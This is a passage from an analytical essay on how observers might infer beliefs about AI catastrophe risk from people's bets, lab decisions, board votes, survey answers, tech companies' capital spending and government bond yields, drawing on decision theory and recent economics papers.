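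The most direct way for an observer to find the probability is to find out separately what money would be worth to the person in each situation. The economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler proposed asking people about hypothetical situations. Mr Smith would say, for instance, whether he would rather have $50 in a world where his wife has survived or $100 in a world where she has died. If he answers many such questions, including some about lotteries over these situations, the observer can work out how much a dollar is worth to him in each world and then get his probabilities from his bets. Similarly, if the woman with the ticket says that a dollar would be worth a hundredth as much to her after a catastrophe, her price of 0.25 cents implies a belief of 20%.

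Baccelli supports this approach but stresses its drawback. Nobody can offer Mr Smith a choice between his wife's survival and her death, so his answers are not choices, and the theorist has to take his word for them. The approach also does not fully solve the case of the devastated husband. His answers would show that he refuses to bet because he is indifferent to money, but not whether he thinks his wife has a 10% or a 90% chance of dying. Anyone's bets on human extinction would likewise leave open how probable that person thinks extinction is.

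Tsakas proposes a solution that relies only on ordinary bets. His example is a woman whose husband is paralysed and may recover within a year. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 10% chance of staying paralysed. If money is worth half as much to her if he stays paralysed, she must think the chance is 18%.

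Now suppose her husband is in a drug trial where a coin toss decided whether he got a new drug or a placebo, and she doesn't know which he got. She cares whether he recovers, but once she knows that, she doesn't care which pill he took. Bets about the pill that count only if he recovers should therefore reveal what she would think about the pill in that case, and bets that count only if he doesn't should do the same for the other case. Say, for example, her bets show that she would put the chance that he got the drug at two thirds if he recovered and 40% if he didn't. Because of the coin toss, these two figures must average 50% when weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, so she must give recovery a 37.5% chance.

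Something similar might work for a limited catastrophe. A government could secretly toss a coin to decide whether to fund a large safety project, and then offer laboratory heads bets on whether it had done so. But half of those bets would pay out only after a catastrophe. Few people would think carefully about a bet that pays out in a ruined economy, and nobody could collect on one that pays out after extinction.

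The woman with the ticket may still have a definite belief. *Realism and representations in decision theory* argues that descriptions of a person can lead to the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. The philosopher Donald Davidson objected that decision theory fails to separate desire from belief empirically, and Mongin (2011) argues that the theory can overcome some of that difficulty. On a realist view like this, the woman does think the catastrophe is 20% likely, but her choices are too little evidence for anyone else to find that out.

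In practice, observers also know something about people's values. If an observer is confident that a dollar after the catastrophe would be worth between a tenth and a hundredth as much to the woman, her price implies a belief between 2.4% and 20%. That range is wide, but it excludes both near-indifference to the risk and near-certainty of catastrophe. Watching her make more bets of the same kind would not narrow it, because its width comes entirely from uncertainty about her values.

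### When the chooser can influence the event

In insurance, moral hazard is the risk that a policy makes its holder careless, or even tempts them to burn down their own house. Decision theorists use the term for any case in which someone can influence the event they are betting on. In Drèze's example, an observer offers an archer $100 for missing a target. The archer will gladly accept because he can miss on purpose, so the observer can learn little from his eagerness about how good a shot he thinks he is.

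Laboratory heads are in a similar position, since they can make an AI catastrophe more or less likely. Suppose one of them thinks a new model would have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if a company released it with the industry's usual precautions, but only a 3% chance with her own company's precautions. She releases it with her company's precautions. Even an observer who knew exactly what she valued could learn only about the 3% from her decision. A government deciding whether to let ten other companies build the same model would need to know about the 30%.

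The laboratory head's choices also reflect her opinion of herself. Baccelli (2019) notes in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* that the problem arises whenever people think they can influence an event, even if they are wrong. If her precautions are useless, her 3% reflects misplaced confidence in her own engineers. An observer may be unable to tell her from someone who thinks AI is harmless in anyone's hands.

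Some economists think that a person's influence over events solves the problem of state-dependent utility. Drèze wrote that moral hazard "resolves the identification problem associated with state-dependent preferences", and Karni has made a similar claim. They argue this because a person with influence has several sets of probabilities, one for each action they might take, and it is harder to find other beliefs that fit all of them.

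Suppose that a laboratory head gives catastrophe a 10% chance if she is careful and a 30% chance if she is hasty. She can choose either at no cost to herself, and she picks whichever makes the most of the bet she has accepted. An observer who wants to explain her choices with different beliefs has to multiply her probability of catastrophe by some number α, multiply her probability of no catastrophe by some number β, and adjust the worth of money to compensate. The new probabilities have to add up to 1 in both cases:

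- If she is careful, 0.1α + 0.9β = 1.
- If she is hasty, 0.3α + 0.7β = 1.

The only solution is α = β = 1, so only her original beliefs fit. If she had no influence, there would be one equation with many solutions.

Baccelli has two replies. One is that influence isn't always varied enough. Suppose the laboratory head distinguishes three outcomes: catastrophe from loss of control, catastrophe from misuse, and no catastrophe. She thinks the two catastrophes are equally likely, and that anything she does to reduce the chance of one reduces the chance of the other by the same amount. She might give each a 5% chance when she is careful and a 15% chance when she is hasty. She can influence all three outcomes, but the same choices would also fit someone who thought that misuse was three times as likely as loss of control, and that money would be worth a third as much after misuse as after loss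 of control. The observer could work out the total chance she gives to catastrophe, but not how much of it comes from loss of control.

Baccelli's other reply, which applies even when the mathematics works, is that Drèze and Karni have replaced one problem with another. The observer in the simpler example learns that the laboratory head gives catastrophe a 10% chance if she is careful and a 30% chance if she is hasty. Both figures depend on her own actions, but the observer wanted her opinion about the world, to use in their own decisions. There may be no way to extract that opinion.

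It is unclear how much this second reply matters for AI. If Amodei is right that the danger depends on what developers and societies do, a government should ask a laboratory how dangerous AI would be with particular precautions, including those that careless companies take, rather than how dangerous AI is as such. The government still can't learn this from the laboratory's own releases, because the laboratory never takes the careless companies' precautions.

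Drèze accepted that his approach is useless for events the person betting cannot affect, such as the weather. Ordinary investors and the governments of small countries are in roughly this position with AI. In the paper with the short proof, Baccelli finds that choices can sometimes identify the beliefs of people without influence, if they do not maximise expected utility. Some people, for instance, consider a range of probabilities and judge each option by whichever makes it look worst. But an observer would have to assume that choices do not change what money is worth in each event, and would need to know a good deal about how a person makes decisions before knowing whether their choices could reveal their beliefs.

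### When the chooser is a group

The examples so far have involved one person choosing, but companies and governments consist of many people who may disagree. For example, a laboratory might have a three-member board, where each member would vote to stop building only if they thought that very powerful AI was near and that nobody could control it. The table shows each member's probabilities. Each member treats the two claims as independent and multiplies their probabilities to get the chance that uncontrollable AI is near.

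| | AI is near | AI is uncontrollable | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes (90%) | Yes (90%) | Yes (81%), so stop |
| Ben | Yes (90%) | No (20%) | No (18%), so continue |
| Chloe | No (20%) | Yes (90%) | No (18%), so continue |
| Votes | 2 to 1 for yes | 2 to 1 for yes | 2 to 1 to continue |

The board continues, although a majority of its members deny that powerful AI is far away and a majority deny that it is controllable. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and it arises here even though every member is rational and the votes were counted correctly. An observer might still infer from the decision that the board thinks powerful AI is either far away or controllable.

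The probability the board gives to uncontrollable AI being near is just as hard to state. The middle member's answer is 18%, and the average of the three answers is 39%. Averaging the answers to each question and then multiplying gives 44%, while multiplying the middle answers to each question gives 81%. The board's decision to continue is not evidence for any one of these figures over the others. If uncontrollable AI would mean catastrophe, all three members believe in danger by the 10% standard, yet the company is still building.

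The best reply is that many groups have ways of forming an official view. The board could vote separately on whether AI is near and whether it is uncontrollable, and bind itself to act on the results. It would then stop, and an observer could fairly say that it believed both claims. If the company instead left the decision to its chief executive, its conduct would be evidence of what she believes. An observer who knows the procedure can at least infer something about the members' beliefs from the decision. If the board votes directly on whether to stop and decides to continue, at least two members must each doubt at least one of the two claims. But outsiders rarely know how a laboratory makes such decisions, and the staff who carry them out may disagree with the board and with one another.

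Beliefs are harder still to infer from a government's conduct, because different agencies control different parts of it. Suppose a trade ministry restricts chip exports to hold back a rival, a defence ministry buys AI because it expects AI to win wars, and a science ministry funds research on controlling AI because its officials fear a catastrophe. An observer who treats the government as one person might conclude that it has a strategy of building AI quickly but carefully, even if the ministries have only divided the budget and nobody in the government holds the beliefs behind such a strategy. Similarly, the American officials who arranged a channel with China for AI incidents need not share President Trump's opinion that fears of extinction are a hoax.

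A government's varied conduct is weaker evidence of fear than one person's, because each agency may have had its own ordinary reason for what it did.

Leaders also change. Suppose a president who fears AI signs a law requiring safety tests, an act four times as likely from a president who believes in danger as from one who believes only in power. Her successor keeps the law because repealing it would be unpopular, but orders the army to deploy AI as fast as possible, an order half as likely from a president who believes in danger. An observer who multiplies the two ratios gets 2 and takes this as mild evidence that the government believes in danger. But the ratio of 4 is evidence about a president who has left office. The successor's order, along with whatever his keeping the law shows about him, is far more useful for predicting what the government will do next.

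A government's lasting commitments may matter more to a treaty partner than any leader's opinion. A law that is hard to repeal can restrain a president who sees no danger, so the law's survival is good evidence of what the state will do but not of what the president believes.

### Asking people as well as watching them

Economists have traditionally distrusted what people say about their expectations. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, found little scientific basis for this distrust. He argues that choices alone are not enough to study decisions under uncertainty, because many combinations of preferences and expectations lead to the same choice. He proposes asking people for their probabilities and combining the answers with data on their choices.

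Manski illustrates the problem with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, offers another player a share of a sum of money, say $100. If the other player refuses, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer $50, and many economists have taken this as evidence that proposers care about fairness. But a selfish proposer may offer $50 if he expects the other player to turn down anything less. Manski considers selfish and fair-minded proposers, each with one of three sets of expectations, and finds that four of the six combinations lead to an offer of $50.

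Asking proposers what they expect helps to tell the selfish from the fair-minded. In Manski's example, suppose a proposer offers $50. If he thinks an offer close to nothing has about a 50% chance of being accepted, rising to certainty at $50, he must be fair-minded, because a selfish person with those expectations would have offered $25. If he thinks the chance equals the share offered, so that an offer of $30 has a 30% chance, he must be selfish, because a fair-minded person would have offered about $67. If he thinks the chance rises from zero to certainty at $50, even an honest answer doesn't show which he is, because both kinds of proposer would offer $50.

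An observer can apply the method to the catastrophe ticket to work out what the woman values. If she says that catastrophe is 20% likely and pays 0.25 cents for the ticket, a dollar must be worth a hundredth as much to her after a catastrophe as it would be without one. The observer can then ask whether that is plausible and use it to interpret her other choices. With a board, the observer can ask each member separately, which would reveal the disagreement between Ana, Ben and Chloe but would not produce a single belief for the board.

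Manski reports that people are generally willing to give probabilities and that their answers are often sensible. In one American survey, men in the labour force put their chance of being without health insurance a year later at 15% on average, and 15% of the men in the next year's survey had none. People do worse with some frightening events. Americans aged 15 and 16 put their chance of dying before they turned 20 at about 20% on average, when the historical rate was 0.4%. Manski's method can tolerate such errors because it requires only that answers faithfully describe what people believe, and a false belief can still explain what someone does. But a laboratory head's sincere estimate may therefore be a poor guide to the actual danger.

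People's answers may also not show how unsure they are. Some people who say 50% seem to mean that they have no idea. Manski suggests letting people give a range, such as 30% to 70%. Ranges would suit estimates of AI catastrophe, which are often vague.

The more serious difficulty is that people with a stake in AI policy may not answer honestly, and observers cannot detect this from their choices. Suppose a laboratory head privately thinks that catastrophe is 2% likely and that a dollar would be worth a tenth as much to her after it. She will pay about 0.2 cents for the ticket. If she tells an observer that catastrophe is 20% likely, perhaps because alarm makes her product sound impressive, the observer will conclude that a dollar would be worth about 1/120 as much to her. Any probability she states, short of 0% or 100%, is consistent with the price she pays, because the price also depends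 on how much a dollar would be worth to her after a catastrophe.

Researchers sometimes encourage honesty with a proper scoring rule, which pays people according to how close their stated probability comes to what happens. One such rule pays $100 minus $100 times the square of the error. Someone who believes that an event is 20% likely does best, on average, to say so. But Manski points out that such rules work only if the person wants to maximize their expected score. Under this rule, a person who believes 20% and says 1% loses only $3.61 on average, too little to matter to an executive who fears that an honest answer would bring regulation. The rule also fails when utility is state-dependent. If the executive believes that catastrophe is 20% likely, but money would be worth a hundredth as much to her afterward, her best answer is 0.25%, the same figure that her bets suggested.

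Manski's remedy therefore needs answers the speaker has little reason to distort. Anonymous surveys can provide some, as can estimates a company prepares for its own planning, since false figures would mislead its own staff. Without such answers, the observer needs to know which way the speaker would like to mislead. If a minister who opposes all regulation of AI admits to a 10% chance of catastrophe, his real estimate is probably at least that high. A laboratory head's answer is harder to interpret, because she might exaggerate the danger to make her models seem powerful or understate it to avoid regulation. The observer can't treat her answer as a minimum or a maximum without knowing which of these she cares about more.

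## Investment in computing

The largest AI investors report every quarter how much they spend on data centres, chips and other equipment, so this spending is the easiest conduct to measure. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the total that five American companies planned to spend in 2026, as of the end of October, at up to $828 billion. Amazon planned to spend $220 billion, Alphabet (Google's parent) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion, and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, up to $88 billion. For comparison, the United States spends roughly $1 trillion a year on defence.

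*AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that the first four companies will spend nearly three times as much as they did two years earlier. Their planned spending rose from about $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $740 billion in October. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, thinks they will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027. Some of the money has little to do with AI. Amazon, which also builds warehouses, spent about $51 billion of its $79 billion on its cloud business in the third quarter of 2026.

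The best-known state programmes are much smaller, and they mostly pay for chips. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided $39 billion for chip factories in the United States. China set up the third phase of its national semiconductor fund in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. In March 2024 India's cabinet approved about 104 billion rupees, or $1.25 billion, for a national AI programme that includes shared computing. The American programme is poor evidence of what Congress thought about AI, because Congress passed it before ChatGPT was released and supporters argued for it largely by citing jobs, secure supplies and competition with China.

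### Transformation, profit, boom or subsidy

A company might spend this much because it expects AI to transform the economy, or only because it expects customers to pay for computing. Demand is strong. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) reports fast growth in Alphabet's and Microsoft's cloud businesses. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in each of the next two years. Fitzgerald counted no mentions of superintelligence when Amazon and Google presented their results.

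At this scale, though, even an ordinary profit requires a very large industry. Google says its servers last about six years. Over that lifetime, $100 billion of servers must bring in about $23 billion a year after running costs to earn a company 10% a year. If the industry spent $1 trillion on servers every year, it would eventually have six years' worth running at once and need about $1.4 trillion a year from them. That is more than 4% of American output in 2026, although the customers are all over the world. Companies that expect to earn this must think AI will be one of the world's biggest businesses, but they need not think it will speed up economic growth or decide wars.

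Fear of missing a boom can justify the spending even when belief in the boom is weaker still. Suppose a company gives an AI boom a 20% chance. An investment of $100 billion would return $300 billion in a boom and nothing otherwise, so its expected return is only $60 billion. But if the company stayed out and the boom came, competitors would destroy its existing business, which is worth another $300 billion. Including the business it would save, the investment is worth 0.2 × $600 billion = $120 billion. That is more than it costs, so the company should invest even though it thinks the boom will probably never come.

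High share prices can also lead companies to invest. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* lists several reasons why the price of an AI asset might be high: buyers may expect large profits or valuable chances to expand, interest rates may be low, or buyers may hope to resell at a higher price. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, shows how temporary optimism can fund a build-out. If the optimism lasts long enough, a later correction lowers share prices but leaves the equipment in place. Data centres can therefore outlast the optimism that funded them, and managers who raised money from optimistic investors may never have shared their view.

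Subsidies also lower how strongly a company must believe in AI's power before it invests. If the government paid half the cost in the example above, the company would invest for the 20% chance alone, even if it had no existing business to protect. The hope of a bailout would have the same effect. But subsidies are a weak explanation for the largest companies' spending, because those companies are using up their own cash. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that all of the five except Microsoft spent more on capital in the third quarter than their operations brought in.

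### Working back from spending to growth

In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) try to calculate how much growth Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle must expect. In their model, companies keep adding AI equipment until the last dollar spent only just pays for itself, so the amount they want rises in proportion to the AI sector's productivity.

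The calculation starts with 2022, when the five companies spent $155 billion. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, so this sum would have maintained a stock worth 155 ÷ 0.25 = $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027 the companies' actual and projected spending comes to $2,452 billion. If productivity has risen by a factor m, that money has to enlarge the stock from 620 to 620m, replace a quarter of the old stock once, and replace a quarter of the new stock in each of the next three years:

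2,452 = 620 × [(m − 1) + 0.25 + 0.75m]

The solution is m ≈ 2.7, which means the spending makes sense if the AI sector has become, or is about to become, 2.7 times as productive. The $1,090 billion included in the total for 2027 is an estimate, since no company had issued a formal plan for that year. If spending in 2027 only matched the $755 billion forecast for 2026, m would be about 2.4.

Because the AI sector starts at about 3% of the economy, this jump would add only about 5% to GDP by 2030. Wachter and Wachter then suppose a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030.

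| Further jumps | Probability | AI's share of output | Addition to GDP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ("moderate") | 25% | 8% | 5% |
| One ("transformative") | 50% | 19% | 20% |
| Two ("singularity") | 25% | 39% | 58% |

Only the first row comes from the spending. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% chances to represent the greatest uncertainty, as in a coin toss, and they note that the resulting range resembles industry forecasts. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth* (2026), Jessica Wachter compares the moderate scenario to the information technology boom of the 1990s. That scenario is far more optimistic than the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise productivity across the economy by about 0.7% in ten years. But someone could expect another 1990s boom without believing that AI will transform the economy.

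The calculation also assumes that companies invest sensibly, as Jessica Wachter agreed when a listener asked. If managers are caught up in a mania, the 2.7 figure reflects that mania. She told another listener that the model leaves out bailouts. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* calls the companies' choices a good measure of their beliefs, but notes that the result depends on assumptions about market power and other matters.

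Competition could also explain some of the spending. If five companies each expect to win most of the same market, together they will build more than the market can use. Wachter and Wachter respond by repeating the calculation for each company separately, and get factors from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. The result therefore doesn't depend on adding the companies together, but a company could still spend this much without expecting AI to become that productive. Oracle, for example, might be spending heavily to take customers from Amazon.

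Even with these doubts, the spending is strong evidence that the companies expect AI to be a huge business. The evidence that they expect a transformation is weaker and comes more from their leaders' statements than from their spending.

### What the fall in AI shares adds

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the S&P 500 index of large American companies dropped 4.4% (Stanciuc, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) attributes the fall to fears that the Democrats' midterm victory would delay data centres, along with tighter financing and doubts about returns. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the American capacity expected in 2028.

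Investors with these worries may believe in AI's power as much as ever. One fund manager told Reuters there was "no question that AI is going to be transformative", but said this did not justify the price of every AI share. The fall makes it easier to check whether companies were spending because of the boom, since those that were should now cut their plans. If Amazon spends "meaningfully more" in 2027, as it told investors in October it would, its managers probably have other reasons for spending.

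An earlier fall gives better evidence about motives. On 14 September 2026, the Nasdaq index fell by 147 points after AI executives had called for a slowdown (CBS News, *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*, 2026). Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, reports that the chipmaker Nvidia lost more than 3% while Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose, as investors picked out companies that could profit by spending less. Those investors seem to have thought that the big buyers of chips would be better off if everyone bought fewer. One would expect this if each company spends partly because it fears being left behind.

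An AI catastrophe is not among the causes Reuters lists for the November fall. This does not show that investors think a catastrophe is unlikely, because even investors who expected one might have no financial reason to sell.

### Why the chance of catastrophe cancels out

Suppose a company can spend a sum K on data centres. If there is no catastrophe, the project has a chance q of succeeding and returning V, and otherwise returns nothing. A catastrophe has probability p whatever the company does, and would make both the data centres and any unspent money worthless. The expected value of each choice is:

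- Investing: (1 − p)qV
- Keeping the money: (1 − p)K

Investing pays if (1 − p)qV > (1 − p)K. Dividing both sides by (1 − p) gives qV > K, so the condition does not depend on p.

For example, let K be $100 billion, V $400 billion and q 0.5. For a company that sees no danger, investing has an expected value of $200 billion, and keeping the money is worth $100 billion. These values fall to $100 billion and $50 billion for a company that gives catastrophe a 50% chance, and to $20 billion and $10 billion for one that gives it a 90% chance. Investing is worth twice as much as keeping the money in every case, so all three companies invest. The example is an extreme form of state-dependent utility, because money is worth nothing after a catastrophe.

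The probability of catastrophe, p, does not cancel if the owners could enjoy the money before the catastrophe. Suppose they would spend K this year, while the data centres would pay off only later. They then compare (1 − p)qV with the whole of K, and with the same numbers they invest only if p is below 50%. Investing is still very weak evidence about their belief in danger, since someone who gives catastrophe a 40% chance would also invest.

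Now suppose the investment itself raises the probability of catastrophe, from p to p + d. Investing pays if:

(1 − p − d)qV > (1 − p)K

With q = 0.5 and V = 4K, this holds unless d exceeds (1 − p)/2. A company that initially thinks catastrophe is 10% likely will therefore invest for the money even if doing so raises the chance to almost 55%. If the expected return qV is only 10% more than K, the company will accept a rise of only about 8 percentage points. A company that is worried about causing a catastrophe is therefore more likely to drop a marginal project than a lucrative one.

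### Counting lives as well as money

Few people care only about money, and a catastrophe might kill the investor and everyone else. Let L be the amount of money that avoiding the catastrophe is worth to the investor, apart from what she would earn or save. Investing is now worth it if:

(1 − p − d)(qV + L) > (1 − p)(K + L)

If d is zero, p cancels again and so does L. An investor who loves her children, cares about everyone alive and gives catastrophe a 50% chance will still invest if the project is profitable and she thinks her money doesn't affect the risk. Many investors can believe this, because competitors would build the data centres anyway.

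If d is above zero, L can matter enormously. With q = 0.5 and V = 4K as before, the largest rise in risk the investor will accept is:

d = (1 − p)K ÷ (2K + L)

A hypothetical executive owns enough of her company to bear $1 billion of the cost. She thinks catastrophe is 10% likely if the company does not invest. She would pay $70 million to avoid a 1% chance of dying, which values her life at $7 billion.

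| What she counts | L | Largest rise in risk she accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Money only | $0 | 45 percentage points |
| Her own life too | $7 billion | 10 points |
| Her life, and $10 for each of 8 billion other people | $87 billion | 1 point |
| Her life, and $100 for each of them | $807 billion | 0.1 points |

Concern for her own life makes the investor more careful, but she would still double the chance of catastrophe for a large enough profit. Even slight concern for strangers has a much bigger effect, because there are so many of them. So if she invests, she probably either thinks her company adds very little to the danger or cares remarkably little about other people. Her choice doesn't show how large she thinks the total danger is.

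Belief in danger can even make someone invest more. Suppose the executive expects the project to return only 80% of its cost, but thinks that a careful company like hers would lower the chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point. If her share of the cost is $1 billion, she should invest if she values the loss from a catastrophe, L, at more than about $35 billion. Valuing each stranger's life at $3.50 is enough for her to reach that figure. An outsider would probably think she invested because she was too optimistic about profits, when her reason was fear of a catastrophe.

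Investors differ greatly in how much they could affect the risk. A pension fund that buys a few Amazon bonds can safely treat d as zero, so its purchase is almost no evidence of how dangerous its managers think AI is. A frontier laboratory that builds the largest training cluster in the world has more reason to think its decision matters, so going ahead is some evidence that its leaders see little danger, especially if no competitor is close behind.

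### Details that could show more

How a company spends its computing budget might reveal beliefs that the total doesn't. Most spending on security has an ordinary explanation, since a trained model is worth stealing and customers want suppliers they can trust. According to *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the American security think tank CNAS, businesses and governments tend to avoid risk and so create demand for safe and secure AI. It would be stronger evidence that a laboratory believes AI is dangerous if it paid for barriers to stop its own model from copying itself out of the data centre, especially a model that only its staff use. No customer is asking for those barriers, although a company might still want them to avoid an embarrassing accident.

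The ability to shut down computers is weak evidence that a company fears AI, because every data centre needs a way to cut the power in a fire, and an operator may also want to use less electricity when the grid is short. A company that fears losing control needs a switch that works even if the AI has taken over the software that runs the building, and it needs to practise using that switch. If $40 billion of chips last four years, leaving them idle for a day wastes about $27 million. A company that regularly accepted this loss to rehearse stopping its own models, when no law required it, would be giving up money for a precaution that makes little sense if AI always obeys.

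Some proposed chips could let outsiders check how much computing a company has used for training, which would make a limit on training enforceable. A company that believed only in AI's power would have little reason to put such chips in its own data centres, because they would help a government restrain it. But it might still install them if regulators made them a condition of exporting chips, or if it expected the limits to hurt competitors more. Installing them early, at extra cost and while leading the field, would be much better evidence that the company believed AI was dangerous.

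Contracts could also reveal what a company believes. Fitzgerald quotes Alphabet as having $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, plus $152 billion of leases that have not yet begun and other obligations. Such commitments make stopping expensive. A company that thought it might have to halt development for safety would want the right to cancel, and might pay extra for it. But that right would also protect a company against weak demand, and a company that feared AI might not bother with it if it expected no one to agree to a halt.

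Published accounts give outsiders little detail about what investment in computing buys. Alphabet reported that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment and 35% on data centres. That split does not show whether any of the money went on ways to switch the servers off. Safety budgets, which cover research and staff as well as equipment, are a separate source of evidence.

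## Bond prices and the beliefs of investors

A catastrophe would destroy a company's data centres and its cash alike, so the company's estimate of the danger may not affect which it chooses. The estimate matters more to someone choosing between spending money now and lending it for 30 years, because a catastrophe in 2045 would stop the loan from being repaid but would not undo a holiday taken in 2026. If many investors expected a catastrophe, fewer should be willing to lend, and borrowers should have to pay more interest.

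Government bonds are the obvious place to check what investors believe. An ordinary bond pays fixed amounts on set dates. Its yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price and keeps it to the end, so yields fall when prices rise. The real interest rate is the return after inflation. Inflation-protected bonds, called TIPS in the United States, provide a fairly direct measure of it because their payments rise with consumer prices.

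### Two reasons for a high interest rate

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that fast growth and a risk of extinction would both raise real interest rates. People who expect to be either much richer or dead in 20 years have little reason to save for that time, and those who expect to be richer may also want to borrow against their future income. In both cases, interest rates have to rise before enough people will lend.

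Economists express this with the Ramsey rule, which goes back to the same Frank Ramsey who worked on bets and probability. Chow and colleagues count the risk of extinction as part of people's impatience. With a separate term for it, the rule is:

r = ρ + m + θg

- r is the real interest rate.
- ρ is impatience, the extra return people want just because the money comes later.
- m is the chance of extinction in any one year.
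- θ is how quickly extra money loses its worth as people get richer. If θ is 2, a person who consumes 1% more values an extra dollar about 2% less.
- g is the yearly growth of consumption per person.

Suppose ρ is 1% and θ is 2. The table gives the interest rate that follows from different beliefs about growth and extinction.

| What investors expect | Growth (g) | Yearly extinction risk (m) | Real interest rate (r) |
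|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth, no danger | 2% | 0% | 5% |
| Fast growth, no danger | 4% | 0% | 9% |
| Ordinary growth, danger | 2% | 4% | 9% |
| Some of each | 3% | 2% | 9% |

An interest rate of 9% would be good evidence that investors are not sceptical about AI, if nothing else could explain it. But it would not show whether they expect AI to make them rich or kill them.

Low rates are more informative, at least about growth. Chow and colleagues define transformative AI that goes well as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year. With ρ at 1% and θ at only 1, investors who expected 30% growth would demand a real rate of 31%, far above anything in recent history. When Chow and colleagues published an early version of their paper as a blog post in January 2023, real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within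 that time or markets were badly wrong. In March 2026 Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates, according to the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

Low rates are much weaker evidence that investors see no danger. A 10% chance of extinction within 30 years, spread evenly, is about 0.35% a year. That would add only 0.35 percentage points to the interest rate, as much as an extra 0.18 points of growth would. So every bond investor could believe in danger, by the usual 10% standard, without visibly affecting rates.

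A minority who feared AI would be even harder to detect in bond prices. Someone who is sure that AI will end the world in 2045 can profit from other people's lack of worry only by borrowing now and spending the money before then. Banks do not lend ordinary people large sums for 30 years without collateral, and any borrower who turned out to be wrong would face a ruinous debt.

### How reliable the rule is

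The link between growth and interest rates has some support. Chow and colleagues compared real rates with professional forecasts of growth, using inflation-protected bonds where they existed and survey forecasts of inflation for a wider group of countries. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, the real rate rose by about half a point on average. But changes in expected growth accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in changes in rates. If θ is about 0.5, as this suggests, growth would have to rise by eight points to raise real rates as much as a 4% yearly risk of extinction would.

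The evidence on death is less direct, because nobody has been able to study how people save before an extinction. Chow and colleagues cite research from Malawi, where people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. College is also a kind of saving, and another study found that people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish it. A threat to everyone would plausibly discourage saving at least as much, since someone who expects only their own death may still save for their children.

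Uncertainty, by contrast, lowers rates. People who don't know whether AI will enrich or impoverish them have a reason to save in case it goes badly. In the version of the rule that allows for this, the rate falls by half of θ² times the variance of growth. Investors who expect 4% growth, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, would accept a rate of about 5%, the same as in the first row of the table, even though they take AI very seriously.

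If AI kept producing new things worth buying, an extra dollar might be as valuable to a rich person as to a poor one. Growth would then not raise interest rates, but the risk of extinction still would, so a high rate would be a sign of fear. To interpret the rate this way, however, an observer would have to know in advance that AI would have this effect.

Investors who believe in danger could push rates up or down, depending on the kind of danger they expect. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a collapse that halves everyone's consumption but leaves the government able to pay its debts. With θ at 2, a dollar would be worth four times as much after the collapse. Investors would want bonds as insurance, which would lower the interest rate by about three points. A 1% chance of extinction would instead raise the rate by one point.

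### What happened when new models came out

Many things besides AI affect the level of interest rates, so AI's effect is easier to see in how rates change when there is news about it. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) study these changes for American government bonds in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

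Yields fell, by an average of more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) for some maturities. The fall began before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models, and lasted for about six weeks after it.

To test whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years, and corrected for having tested many different bonds. If releases had no effect, a pattern as strong as theirs would appear about 4% of the time when looking at 15 trading days either side of the release, and 13% of the time when looking at 30. The evidence from all the releases together is therefore suggestive but not overwhelming.

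Yields fell mainly around releases that brought good news about AI progress. Andrews and Farboodi sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. The typical forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. In the first group, chance would produce such a pattern of falling yields less than 1% of the time in the shorter window and 4% of the time in the longer one. Yields did not change significantly around the 13 disappointing releases.

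One possible reason the 13 "bad" releases did not raise yields is that they were not very disappointing. On a different Metaculus question, whether human-level AI would exist before 2040, the forecast probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around these releases and 1.3 points around the 17 "good" ones.

Andrews and Farboodi use a simple model, similar to the Ramsey rule, to convert the falls into changes of belief. They find little sign that uncertainty about growth changed, so m and θg together must have fallen by 0.098 percentage points at the average release. If investors changed their minds only about growth, and θ is 2, they lowered their forecast of yearly growth by 0.049 points. If they did so only about extreme outcomes, they lowered their estimate of the yearly probability of one by 0.098 points.

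An "extreme outcome" here can be either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters, and a bond's payment is worthless in both cases. So even an observer who knew that investors had come to think extreme outcomes less likely would not know whether they had become less afraid or less hopeful.

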